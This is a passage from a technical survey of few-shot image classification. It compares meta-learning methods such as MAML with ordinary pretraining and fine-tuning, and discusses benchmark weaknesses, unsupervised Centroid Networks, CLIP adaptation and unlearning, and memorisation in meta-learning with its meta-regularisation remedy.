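How a network is adapted to new tasks can matter even more. In *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022), Miranda, Wang and colleagues trained the same small network in several ways and tried two kinds of adaptation on miniImageNet. The accuracies below are in percent.

| Training | Five MAML inner steps | Logistic regression on fixed features |
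|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 34.2 | 40.2 |
| Ordinary classifier | 25.1 | 60.1 |
| MAML | 62.4 | 59.7 |

The ordinary classifier scores close to chance when it has to learn a task in five gradient steps, which it was not trained to do. With a properly fitted head, its features are as good as MAML's. Raghu and colleagues used cosine comparison, which needs no fitting, so this problem did not affect their baseline. Its 39.7% is therefore more likely due to how they trained the network than to any inherent weakness of ordinary training.

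### Matched training and task diversity

Miranda and colleagues also thought that the comparisons favouring plain classifiers were unfair to MAML. Tian and colleagues, for example, compared their ResNet-12 with a MAML score of 48.7% from a small network with 32 filters per layer. To remove such differences, Miranda and colleagues gave both methods the same network and optimiser and trained both until they stopped improving. They did this with a small convolutional network and with a ResNet-12, on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, a similar benchmark made from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

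The two methods' confidence intervals overlapped in all but one case, where the ordinary classifier did worse. The group concluded that the methods are equivalent on these benchmarks, which is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, because overlapping intervals can hide a real difference. With the small network, MAML scored 62.4 ± 1.6% and the ordinary classifier scored 60.1 ± 1.4%, so MAML could still have a two-point advantage. The two kinds of training also produced different features in the network's body, even though the final predictions were similar.

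Miranda and colleagues suggest that the methods tie because the tasks in these benchmarks are too much alike. To measure this, they introduced the diversity coefficient, the average distance between two tasks drawn from a benchmark. They compute it in three steps:

1. Take one fixed network, the probe, and fit its last layer to a task.
2. For each weight $w$ of the probe, compute the average squared gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$. The result is a list of numbers $F_\tau$ for task $\tau$, with high values for the weights that matter most to the task.
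3. Compare the lists for many pairs of tasks and average the distances:

$$\text{div}(B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1\neq\tau_2}\left[1-\frac{F_{\tau_1}\cdot F_{\tau_2}}{\lVert F_{\tau_1}\rVert\,\lVert F_{\tau_2}\rVert}\right]$$

Squared gradients are never negative, so the distance runs from 0, when two tasks depend on the same weights in the same proportions, to 1, when they depend on entirely different ones. Suppose the probe had only three weights. Tasks with the lists (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1) both depend mainly on the first weight, and their distance is 0.06. The distance between (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 4) is 0.94.

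Using 500 tasks, or 124,750 pairs, the group obtained diversity values between 0.06 and 0.12 for miniImageNet and between 0.06 and 0.10 for CIFAR-FS. They call these low because the scale ends at 1. However, the miniImageNet value nearly doubles from one probe to another, and it is hard to know what counts as high without a range of real benchmarks for comparison. The result also depends on how diversity is defined. An earlier version of the work, *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (Miranda, Wang and Koyejo, 2021), compared a network's responses to the query images of different tasks and reported a diversity of zero for miniImageNet. It reported zero even for a network with random weights, so that measure may have been insensitive.

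If low diversity explains the tie, MAML should do better where diversity is high. A follow-up, *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023), found that pretrained networks scored higher on average on low-diversity datasets, while MAML scored higher on average on high-diversity ones. This supports the idea that the better method depends on the tasks. But both differences were small relative to the spread of the scores, so the results don't support the idea that choosing the better method raises scores much. *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (2025) points out that the comparison also centres on MAML, the simplest of the meta-learning algorithms.

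### Pairing training methods with adaptation methods

A few-shot score depends on both how well a network was trained and how well it was adapted. Luo and colleagues separated the two effects in 2023 by testing each of 25 trained networks, some meta-trained and some not, with each of eight adaptation methods, from cosine comparison to fine-tuning every weight. They used 5-way 5-shot tasks from nine datasets in Meta-Dataset and left out ImageNet because some of the networks had trained on it.

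They wanted to know whether the best way to adapt depends on how the network was trained. Let $\text{Avg}(a,i)$ be the average accuracy of training method $a$ with adaptation method $i$, and $\text{CI}(a,i)$ half the width of its 95% confidence interval. Method $b$ ranks at least as high as method $a$ if, for every $i$,

$$\text{Avg}(a,i)-\text{CI}(a,i)<\text{Avg}(b,i)+\text{CI}(b,i)$$

In other words, $b$ is never clearly worse than $a$, whichever adaptation method is used. The same rule, with the roles reversed, ranks the adaptation methods. Training and adaptation are "uncorrelated" if the rule gives a single ordering of all the training methods and a single ordering of all the adaptation methods. A researcher could then pick the best of each separately and be sure of getting the best combination.

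Luo and colleagues conclude that training and adaptation methods are uncorrelated, so the ranking of trained models does not depend on how they are adapted. The pattern in their grid is strong, but it has at least one exception. With cosine comparison, a 50-layer Prototypical Network trained on ImageNet scores 63.7%, below the 65.4% of FEAT, a meta-learning method with a ResNet-12 trained on miniImageNet. With full fine-tuning, the Prototypical Network scores 78.4% and FEAT 76.8%. The intervals are only ± 0.4 points, so the change in order is real, and "nearly uncorrelated" would be more accurate.

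The table gives part of the grid, for ResNet-12 networks that all trained on miniImageNet. The accuracies are in percent.

| Training | Nearest class average | Logistic regression | Fine-tuning of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 59.7 | 60.0 | 73.1 |
| Prototypical Networks | 63.7 | 64.5 | 74.2 |
| MetaOptNet | 65.8 | 66.0 | 75.0 |
| Ordinary classifier | 67.0 | 67.1 | 74.9 |
| Meta-Baseline | 67.3 | 67.6 | 75.0 |
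| FEAT | 69.1 | 69.2 | 76.8 |

The ordinary classifier beats MAML, Prototypical Networks and MetaOptNet when features are fixed, but FEAT beats it in every column, so meta-training is not always weaker. Fine-tuning shrinks most of the gaps. For example, Prototypical Networks trail the ordinary classifier by 3.3 points with class averages and by 0.7 after fine-tuning. MAML's fine-tuning score is less reliable than the others because its normalisation layers used the query images, which Luo and colleagues consider an unfair advantage.

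Adaptation clearly improves accuracy on these tasks. The ordinary classifier rises from 66.96% with class averages to 74.89% with full fine-tuning. A fitted head accounts for only 0.2 points of this gain, so nearly all of it comes from changing the body. On miniImageNet, by contrast, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.1 points when Raghu and colleagues froze MAML's body. The most likely reason for the difference is that Luo and colleagues' networks had trained on miniImageNet photographs, and the features they learned were less suited to classifying aircraft models, fungi, traffic signs and handwritten characters.

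This result is evidence for adaptation at test time but not for meta-training, because the network that gained eight points from fine-tuning had not been meta-trained. Fine-tuning is ordinary gradient descent. The gain does not require many examples, since Luo and colleagues found fine-tuning to be the best adaptation method even in 5-way 1-shot tasks. The main drawback of fine-tuning is that it takes far longer than computing a few averages.

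What the network learned beforehand still matters a lot. A 50-layer classifier trained on the whole of ImageNet reached 79.0% with class averages alone, more than the miniImageNet classifier reached after fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues also found that the error on new tasks falls as a power law in the number of training classes, while the number of images per class matters much less.

### Two research communities on one benchmark

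Researchers in transfer learning also fit pretrained networks to new tasks, but they had mostly used larger networks and their own benchmarks. *A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches* (Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) combined one benchmark from each community into VTAB+MD. The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) contributes 18 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each, including medical images, satellite images and simulated scenes. Meta-Dataset contributes small, randomly sampled tasks from eight sources.

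The strongest method was Big Transfer (BiT), a 101-layer network that is trained in the ordinary supervised way and then has all its weights fine-tuned. Among methods trained only on ImageNet, it led by at least 3.5 points on the Meta-Dataset part and 10.4 points on VTAB. When trained on a private collection of 300 million images, its lead grew to 7.8 and 14.4 points.

These leads do not isolate the effect of ordinary training, because the competing networks had only 18 or 34 layers. Meta-learning is harder to scale up, since each training step processes a whole task, which can include hundreds of images. When Dumoulin and colleagues shrank BiT to 18 layers and gave it smaller images, it fell behind the two best few-shot methods, CrossTransformers and SUR, on the Meta-Dataset part but still beat both on VTAB. A meta-learning method can thus do better than ordinary training on tasks like those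 it trained for and worse on other kinds.

Even the full-size BiT lost to CrossTransformers and SUR on Omniglot characters and Quick Draw sketches, which look very different from ordinary photographs. SUR's result is weak evidence for meta-learning because SUR selects among several networks trained with ordinary supervision, some of them on other characters and sketches. CrossTransformers are better evidence because they were trained on small tasks and only on ImageNet.

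Too little adaptation again seems to have limited some meta-learning methods. ProtoMAML, a version of MAML whose head starts from class averages, did poorly on much of VTAB. Dumoulin and colleagues think the harm from taking so few gradient steps outweighed the benefit of its meta-trained starting weights. But VTAB gives each task 1,000 images, which favours methods that can train longer and makes it a weaker test of learning from five.

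### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

By 2026, researchers usually started from much larger pretrained models. Many used CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions from 400 million pairs and can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced FewTrans, a benchmark for such models. Its ten datasets include textures, satellite images, sketches, fungi and plant diseases. Each task has 2 to 15 classes, with at most ten training images per class and unequal numbers between classes. The benchmark draws 600 tasks from each dataset because the choice of examples can change the result greatly. On 1-shot tasks from the satellite images, the same model could score below 50% or above 80%.

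FewTrans also changes how researchers choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate. Earlier studies often tuned them on a large validation set from the same dataset, which someone with five labelled images would not have. Cross-validation on the support set does not solve the problem, since a class with one example cannot be split. FewTrans instead finds reasonable settings on a separate dataset, builds a grid of values around them, and adapts the model once with every combination. For a query image $x$ it averages the class scores $g_i(x)$ of the $N$ adapted models:

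$$S(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i(x)$$

On the satellite images, models trained with nine combinations of learning rates scored between 42.5% and 71.0%, and the averaged model scored 70.2%. The method therefore comes close to the best setting without having to identify it. It also penalises algorithms that work only with precise settings. On the aircraft images, however, the averaged model scored 63.4%, higher than any of the nine. Part of a FewTrans score can thus come from combining several models, a benefit that a user who trains only one would not get.

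The choice of pretrained model affected accuracy most. With all weights fine-tuned, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet averaged 68.9%, while DINOv2-base, pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images, averaged 85.3%. Accuracy varied much less between adaptation methods. With CLIP's image encoder, a new linear head on fixed features scored 77.2%, full fine-tuning 81.0%, and the best specialised method 82.3%. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, scored 81.2%.

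Full fine-tuning did better when the task also used CLIP's text encoder, averaging 82.7% compared with 80.1% to 81.5% for six methods designed specifically for CLIP. Fine-tuning only the text encoder scored 83.8%. On classes absent from the support set, all six methods did worse than CLIP with no adaptation, while full fine-tuning did two points better.

Full fine-tuning did slightly worse than methods that train few weights in the image-only tests, so Luo and colleagues overstate its advantage by calling it consistently better. They also found that full fine-tuning changed the weights of each block much less than LoRA did but changed the features in the last layers more, so small weight changes do not mean that a network has hardly adapted.

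Earlier studies of CLIP concluded that full fine-tuning fails with few examples because the model has too many weights and overfits. Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, traced the failure to the optimiser. They fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP on 11 datasets, using the same learning rate for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and for Adam, the more common choice. These are the middle-sized model's average accuracies, in percent.

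| Labelled images per class | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.8 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 77.8 | 11.4 |
| 16 | 83.0 | 31.1 |

Without any adaptation the model scores 64.1%, so Adam destroyed most of its existing ability. Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. With so few images, this average was much smaller than it would have been on the full training data, so the steps were too large. On three datasets, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's.

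To test this explanation, Mrabah and colleagues lowered Adam's learning rate so that its first step matched that of SGD. Adam's average accuracy across six datasets rose from 14.5% to 76.0%, compared with 74.9% for SGD. Adam is therefore usable, and the problem was its step size. This also fits the results in FewTrans, where full fine-tuning with Adam worked well at much lower learning rates. On average, full fine-tuning with SGD beat the methods that train few weights, at every number of examples.

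CLIP scored 64.1% without adaptation. One labelled image per class raised this by only 8.7 points, and sixteen raised it by 18.9. The rest of the score came from pretraining and the class names, and CLIP's 400 million captioned training images may have included many of those classes. A high score on such a benchmark mostly measures what the model had learned before adaptation, so the gain over the unadapted model better indicates how much it learned from the examples.

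## Classifying new images with the example labels hidden

The older benchmarks, like those for CLIP, may mostly measure what a system learned beforehand. Researchers can check this by hiding the labels of the support images and seeing how far the score falls. *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks Too Simple?* (Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) did this with a variant of Prototypical Networks.

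Two puzzles introduce the idea. In the first, the reader has to group handwritten characters from the Mongolian alphabet. This is easy even for someone who can't read Mongolian, because drawings of the same character obviously belong together. The second shows shapes that differ in form, colour and border style. A red circle could go with the other circles or with the other red shapes, and the pictures alone don't show which grouping is right, so someone has to give labelled examples or state the rule.

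Omniglot and miniImageNet resemble the Mongolian puzzle because a class is always a character in Omniglot and a kind of object in miniImageNet. Huang and colleagues argue that a system can learn what counts as a class during meta-training, then find the classes of a new task from unlabelled images.

### How Centroid Networks group the images

Their method, Centroid Networks, handles a 5-way 5-shot task as follows:

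1. Train the body of a Prototypical Network on labelled training tasks in the usual way. On some datasets, the training also penalises features that are widely scattered within a class.
2. At test time, hide the labels of the 25 support images and compute the images' features.
3. Cluster the features into five groups of five, and take the average of each group as its centroid.
4. Match the groups to the classes. There are 120 ways to pair five groups with five classes, and the method takes the pairing that agrees with the most support labels.
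5. Give each query image to the class with the nearest centroid.

Step 4 is needed because clustering can group the frog images but can't determine which label number this task assigns to them. Pairing clusters with labels at random would score no better than guessing.

Ordinary K-means clustering alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the average of its points. It does not limit group size. Suppose each image is represented by one number, with three frogs at 0, 1 and 5 and three phones at 6, 7 and 8. The two groups with the smallest total squared distance to their centroids are 0 and 1 in one group and the other four points in the other, which puts one frog with the phones. If each group must contain three images, the best grouping separates the frogs from the phones.

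Sinkhorn K-means adds this size requirement. With $z_i$ for the features of image $i$, $c_j$ for the centroid of group $j$, and $p_{ij}$ for the share of image $i$ that belongs to group $j$, it minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\lVert z_i-c_j\rVert^2+\gamma\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\log p_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_j p_{ij}=1,\quad\sum_i p_{ij}=K$$

where $K$ is the number of support images per class. The term with $\gamma$ favours softer assignments, in which an image can belong partly to several groups. For given centroids, the algorithm starts from $\exp(-\lVert z_i-c_j\rVert^2/\gamma)$. It then rescales these values in turn, so that each image's shares add up to 1 and each group's shares add up to $K$, until both conditions hold. After that it moves each centroid to the weighted average of its images and repeats the process.

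### Scores with and without labels

The table compares Prototypical Networks, which use the support labels, with Centroid Networks, which do not use them until the matching step. Accuracies are in percent. All tasks have five examples per class except those from Meta-Dataset, where the number varies.

| Test tasks | Network | Labels given | Labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way | Four layers | 99.7 | 99.1 |
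| Omniglot, 20-way | Four layers | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| miniImageNet, 5-way | Four layers | 71.3 | 57.6 |
| miniImageNet, 5-way | ResNet-12 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| tieredImageNet, 5-way | ResNet-12 | 84.0 | 75.4 |
| Birds, after training on miniImageNet, 5-way | ResNet-12 | 61.4 | 44.6 |
| Meta-Dataset, Omniglot | ResNet-18 | 81.9 | 66.3 |
| Meta-Dataset, aircraft | ResNet-18 | 69.4 | 57.5 |
| Meta-Dataset, traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 49.9 | 22.7 |

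With the example labels hidden, Centroid Networks fully solve only Omniglot. On miniImageNet, hiding the labels lowers the larger network's score by almost 11 points, but it keeps 82% of the margin over guessing that it had with labels. On the bird tasks, it keeps only 60%. On the traffic signs, which Meta-Dataset leaves out of training, the score falls by more than half.

The Omniglot result also depends on the easier version of the dataset, which mixes alphabets. When Huang and colleagues clustered all the characters of one alphabet (20 to 47 characters, with 20 drawings of each), they put 86.8% of the drawings in the right group.

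### How much information the method still gets

The support images still provide information about the task when their labels are hidden. There are about $6\times10^{14}$ ways to number 25 images from 1 to 5 with five images per number, so the support labels carry about 49 bits of information. Choosing one of the 120 ways to pair clusters with labels uses about 7 of those bits. Clustering has to supply the other 42, which it does almost perfectly on Omniglot. This differs from memorisation, in which a system ignores the support set, because Centroid Networks need the support images to form clusters.

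The method is also given the number of classes and the number of images in each, which someone with a folder of unlabelled photographs usually wouldn't have. This information probably helps a lot. With a four-layer network on miniImageNet, ordinary K-means scored 39.4% and Sinkhorn K-means 54.8%, compared with 68.7% for Prototypical Networks with labels. Ordinary K-means kept 40% of Prototypical Networks' lead over guessing, and Sinkhorn K-means kept 71%. On Omniglot, ordinary K-means scored 85.2% and Sinkhorn K-means 98.9%. The known group sizes may not account for all of the difference, since Huang and colleagues think that soft assignments also help the algorithm avoid poor solutions.

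The test is uninformative in 1-shot tasks. Each support image is its own group, so Centroid Networks make the same predictions as Prototypical Networks.

Huang and colleagues also proposed dividing the score without labels by the score with labels, to measure how consistent a benchmark's class definitions are. A high ratio is good evidence of consistency, but a low one has several possible explanations. For example, the ratio is 99% on standard Omniglot and 81% on the Omniglot tasks in Meta-Dataset, although a class is a handwritten character in both. The Meta-Dataset tasks differ in other ways, such as their unequal class sizes, and the network had also trained on seven other datasets. On miniImageNet, the ratio rises from 81% to 87% with a larger network, so it partly measures the quality of the features. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can depend heavily on the architecture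 and settings.

Each Meta-Dataset task comes from a single source dataset, so a system can usually tell from the images whether it should sort birds or traffic signs. Scores without labels may be lower on Meta-Dataset mostly because its images are harder to cluster.

### Tasks in which the same image changes class

Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Few-Shot Generalization with Attributes*, built a benchmark of celebrity face photographs that does work like the shapes puzzle. In one task, a smiling face with glasses is a positive example because of the glasses, and the negative examples are faces without them. In another, the same face is positive because of the smile. No single way of grouping the faces fits both tasks, so the system needs the support labels to tell which attribute matters. The attributes used in testing are also unlabeled during training.

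With five positive and five negative examples, Prototypical Networks scored 72.1% and ANIL 71.2%, where guessing would score 50%. The task is hard partly because so few examples can fit several attributes. If all five people with glasses are also smiling, either attribute could be the one that defines the class. Even a classifier given every face's true attributes scored only 91.1%, though it reached 98.2% with 20 examples of each kind.

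Training on the labelled attributes can also cause a network to discard details that later tasks require. A network trained without attribute labels, only to recognise differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same photograph, scored 73.5%. Further training on the labelled attributes raised its score to 79.0%. For each new task, both versions kept the network's body fixed and fitted only a logistic regression, which can weight some features and ignore others. A task can therefore require the support labels without requiring new features.

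Ren and colleagues suggest that feature reuse works so well on the older benchmarks because of how researchers split the classes. If researchers divide one dataset's classes at random, the training and test classes probably share most of their attributes. A network that has learned to recognize fur, wheels and leaves from the training classes can then reuse those features on the test classes.

### Moving the test classes further away

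Arnold and Sha (2021), in *Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning*, tested splits that deliberately separate the training classes from the test classes. They averaged the features of all the images in each class to get one point per class. They then searched for a split in which the training and test classes form two compact groups a chosen distance $R$ apart. The search objective includes a penalty proportional to $(D-R)^2$, where $D$ is the actual distance between the groups. A large $R$ produces a hard benchmark from the same images.

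On the hardest splits, the methods that change the whole network did best. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracies in percent.

| Method | Body on a new task | miniImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL | Fixed | 54.4 | 49.3 | 77.9 |
| Prototypical Networks | Fixed | 60.4 | 50.5 | 85.5 |
| Ordinary classifier with class averages | Fixed | 61.9 | 53.0 | 82.3 |
| MAML | Changes | 62.3 | 55.7 | 86.4 |
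| Fine-tuning | Changes | 70.5 | 71.0 | 83.4 |

On Arnold and Sha's split of miniImageNet, MAML beats ANIL by almost eight points. On the usual split, the two methods tied when Oh and colleagues tested them with a 12-layer network. ANIL's near-tie with MAML therefore seems to depend partly on test classes that resemble the training classes. The pattern is weaker for faces, where Prototypical Networks beat fine-tuning. Arnold and Sha designed their splits to make previously learned features as unhelpful as possible, so the results show that adapting the network's body can matter a great deal, but not how often it does in practice.

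### Pretraining on the same dataset or a different one

Even in a hard split of miniImageNet, the training and test images come from the same dataset. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) measures how much this helps by comparing three conditions: no pretraining, where the network learns from the support set alone; pretraining on other classes from the test dataset; and pretraining on a different dataset.

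The comparison covers eight datasets: miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS, Omniglot, three other collections of historical or handwritten symbols, music notation, and medical scans of organs. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues used Matching, Prototypical and Relation Networks on tasks with 5 or 20 classes and 1, 5 or 10 examples per class. They also tested whether fine-tuning on the support set could make up for unsuitable pretraining. The figures are average gains in percentage points.

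| Pretraining | Gain over no pretraining | Further gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Other classes from the same dataset | 33.4 | 1.4 |
| A different dataset | 23.8 | 7.7 |

Pretraining on the same dataset adds 9.7 points more than pretraining on a different one. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call this an optimistic bias, because people who need few-shot learning often lack a large labelled collection of closely related images. This is a fair description for a rare disease but less so for a new bird species, because labelled photographs of other birds are plentiful.

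Fine-tuning makes up roughly two-thirds of the difference. It helps much more after pretraining on a different dataset than after pretraining on the same one, where it slightly lowers accuracy with one example per class. Standard benchmarks therefore require little adaptation, partly because of where their training images come from.

The size of the 9.7-point gap is less certain than its direction, because the datasets differ in number of classes as well as subject. Omniglot has 1,623 characters, while the organ scans have only 11 classes, and Luo and colleagues found that the number of training classes strongly affects accuracy. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because the same-dataset advantage also appears for Egyptian hieroglyphs, where the network had only about 14 classes to pretrain on.

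The scores are also low. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues rescaled every image to 40 × 40 pixels and pretrained for only 4,000 small tasks. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, pretraining on other Omniglot characters gave 62.3%, far below the usual scores on this benchmark, and pretraining on other datasets gave 43.4% on average. On miniImageNet, pretraining on the same dataset was only two points better than pretraining on other datasets, although six of those seven datasets contained symbols or scans instead of photographs. The networks may have learned too little from the miniImageNet photographs to show a larger advantage.

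The same dataset is not always the best choice. On 20-way 5-shot Omniglot, it gave 61.7%, while others gave between 45.5% and 72.6%.

To predict which outside dataset would help most, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured how similar the datasets were in four ways:

- They compared simple properties such as brightness, the number of classes and the kind of subject.
- They measured how much the images of two datasets overlap in the feature space of a fixed network.
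- They trained a network on the support set of the test task and checked how compactly it grouped the images of the other dataset.
- They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the support images, then checked how well it rebuilt images from the other dataset.

No single measure had a correlation above 0.37 with the gain from pretraining, but a weighted combination reached 0.75. Datasets chosen by this combined score came within a median of 1.4 points of the best choice. That may be optimistic for new data, because Galan-Cuenca and colleagues chose the combination using the gains they measured on these eight datasets. The measures also compare whole datasets, so they don't show how close a particular test class is to the nearest training class, although the paper points out that miniImageNet contains pairs as similar as meerkat and ferret.

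### Removing the test classes from CLIP

With CLIP, the overlap may include the test classes themselves. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, tried to remove those classes from the trained model. Their method uses average squared gradients to find the weights that matter much more for the test classes than for a few other datasets, then shrinks those weights. Afterwards, CLIP could name hardly any of the test images from the class names alone, but its accuracy on five unrelated datasets fell by about three points or less.

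"Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks" uses an unlearning technique to remove CLIP's knowledge of seven datasets, then tests 13 few-shot methods on them with 1 to 16 examples per class. Accuracy fell by about 55 points on average. CoOp, which tunes the text prompt that CLIP compares with each image, dropped from 71.4% to 15.3%.

A drop this large could mean that the methods had relied on what CLIP had already learned about the classes, or that removing this knowledge had damaged the model. To find out which, Kravets and colleagues trained smaller versions of CLIP on ImageNet, leaving out all the dogs, birds or vehicles. Most few-shot methods did about as badly on the omitted classes as on classes that a model had learned and then unlearned. CLIP-LoRA, for example, scored 9.8% on birds omitted from training and 13.8% on unlearned birds. This supports the unlearning method, but the smaller models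 were trained on far fewer images than the original CLIP, so they had less general knowledge that could help them classify unfamiliar birds.

Kravets and colleagues' own method, SEPRES, did much better. It tunes prompts inside the model and adds trainable numbers to the final text features. It averaged 56.4% after the removal and reached 76.9% with 16 examples per class, so the other methods' low scores partly reflect how they adapt. But SEPRES scored 34.7% on unlearned birds and only 17.5% on birds the model had never seen. The removal therefore probably leaves traces of the old classes that a suitable method can recover, and SEPRES's scores may overstate how well it learns something new.

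## Tasks that the test input alone gives away

Some systems answer each query from the query input and the trained weights alone, without the support labels or even the support images, which Centroid Networks do use. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) called this memorisation in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* and showed that meta-training itself can produce it.

### Recalling the pose of a familiar object

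In the main example, the system receives a grey-scale image of an object on a table and must predict how far the object is rotated from its reference pose. Each object is a separate task. The support set contains images of the object at 15 known angles, and the query set contains images of it at 15 other angles.

The reference pose is arbitrary, so nobody could work out the angle of a new object from one picture without the support set. But meta-training uses only 50 objects, and they are easy to tell apart. A network can learn to recognise each one, store its reference pose in the weights, and work out the angle from the query picture alone. It then has a low training error without ever using the support set, but fails on the 15 test objects.

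This can happen because the pose tasks are not mutually exclusive. A given picture of a chair always has the same answer, so one fixed function can solve all 50 tasks.

Shuffling the labels prevents this in classification, but it makes no sense for many other problems. Yin and colleagues imagine a system that recommends drugs from a patient's symptoms, with the patient's past responses to drugs as the support set. Symptoms and the right drug are related, so designers can't assign drugs at random. The system might learn to recognise the training patients and ignore their past responses, then do no better on new patients than an ordinary model trained on everyone's data.

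### Comparing two amounts of information

Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as

$$I(\hat y^*;D\mid x^*,\theta)=0$$

where $x^*$ is the query input, $\theta$ the trained weights, $D$ the support set and $\hat y^*$ the system's prediction. The left side is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the support set reduces uncertainty about the prediction for someone who already knows the query input and the weights. If it is zero, the prediction carries no information about the support set, and swapping in the support set of another task makes no difference.

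Whether ignoring the support set is a fault depends on $I(y^*;D\mid x^*)$, which measures how much the support set $D$ reveals about the true answer $y^*$ beyond what the test input $x^*$ already gives. If this is near zero, the benchmark needs no adaptation, and a system loses nothing by ignoring the support set. If it is large and the system uses none of that information, the system has memorised. A network that always gives the same answer also meets the formal definition of memorisation, so the failure should be called that only if the network does well on its training tasks.

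The second quantity can differ between training and testing. Once a network has learned the reference poses of the 50 training objects, their support sets add almost nothing, but the support sets for the 15 new objects are essential.

### A sine wave with and without its amplitude

In a simpler example, the system must predict points on a sine wave, $y=A\sin(u)$ plus a little noise. The amplitude $A$ differs between tasks, and the support set contains a few points from the curve.

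Suppose that the amplitude $A$ is either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and that the query is at $u=\pi/2$, where the sine is 1. Ignoring noise, the answer equals $A$. If the input contains only $u$, the system needs the support set to determine $A$, and almost any single point on the curve is enough. The support set then provides one bit of information about the answer. If the input also includes $A$, the support set adds zero bits, and a system could get a perfect score without using it.

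Yin and colleagues trained on 20 amplitudes between 0.1 and 4 and included a code for the amplitude in the input. At test time they drew new amplitudes from the whole range and supplied a random code, so the support set, which had been unnecessary in training, became essential. Without the code, the two methods they tried, MAML and the conditional neural process (CNP), had solved the problem easily. A CNP condenses the support set into a list of numbers and feeds it to the network that makes the prediction.

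With the code, in the harder of two settings, the mean squared error was 0.46 for MAML and 0.91 for the CNP. Always predicting a sine wave of average amplitude would give about 0.7, which is better than the CNP did. In the easier setting, MAML's error fell to 0.13, while the CNP's was 0.92. "Complete memorisation" therefore describes the CNP better than MAML, whose inner loop always takes gradient steps on the support set and can partly recover from a bad starting point.

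### Fixed labels on Omniglot and miniImageNet

To produce the same failure in image classification, Yin and colleagues gave each training class a fixed number, so a character that was output 7 in one task was output 7 in every task that contained it. The table compares MAML with a version that uses their remedy, meta-regularisation. "Before adaptation" means accuracy on training tasks before any inner step. All figures are percentages.

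| Method and measure | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, training tasks before adaptation | 99.2 | 45.1 | 99.4 | 21.0 |
| MAML, test tasks | 7.8 | 50.7 | 26.3 | 41.6 |
| Meta-regularised MAML, training tasks before adaptation | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Meta-regularised MAML, test tasks | 83.3 | 94.1 | 43.6 | 53.8 |

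On 1-shot Omniglot, MAML scores 7.8%, compared with 5% for guessing. Its accuracy on the training tasks after adaptation is close to 100%, so anyone looking only at that figure would think training had gone well.

Accuracy before adaptation shows whether the test input alone gives the task away. With shuffled class numbers, it should stay at chance. If it is already 99.2%, the inner loop can add at most 0.8 points. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) plots this accuracy during training and finds that it climbs as MAML memorises, while accuracy on new tasks stays low. Memorisation can therefore be detected before the final test.

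Low accuracy before adaptation is less informative. On 5-shot miniImageNet, MAML scored 21.0% before adaptation, almost exactly chance, yet its test accuracy was 12 points below the regularised version's and also below the 51.0% of a simple nearest-neighbour comparison. MAML was using the support sets of its training tasks, but in a way that carried over poorly to new classes. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) calls this learner overfitting. It reports that MAML with fixed labels could fall into either failure on miniImageNet, depending only on the random start. Results also varied widely between runs on 5-shot Omniglot, where the average of 45.1% had a standard deviation of 38.9 points.

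### Limiting what the network can store

A network that has memorised 50 poses must hold more information than one that works out each pose from the support set. Meta-regularisation penalises that information, and Yin and colleagues tried two versions of it.

The first works on activations, the values that pass through the network. It inserts a noisy summary $z^*$ of the query input and adds a penalty to the training loss:

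$$\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far the distribution of $z^*$ is from standard random noise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $z^*$ were pure noise, it would contain nothing about the query picture. So the penalty limits how much the network can learn from that picture, which should make it get the other information it needs from the support set.

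The penalty sometimes failed on the pose task, depending on the learning rate. Yin and colleagues suspect that the network kept the penalty small by computing the angle first and passing only the angle through $z^*$. An angle is a single number, so it takes few bits.

The second version penalises the weights instead. It treats each weight as a random draw from a normal distribution with a learned mean and spread, and adds

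$$\beta\,D_{KL}\big(N(\theta_\mu,\theta_\sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)$$

Storing many reference poses requires setting many weights precisely, which this penalty discourages. In MAML, the penalty applies only to weights that the inner loop does not update, so the network can still adapt. On the sine waves, the weights attached to the amplitude code shrank almost to zero, which is direct evidence that the network had stopped using the code.

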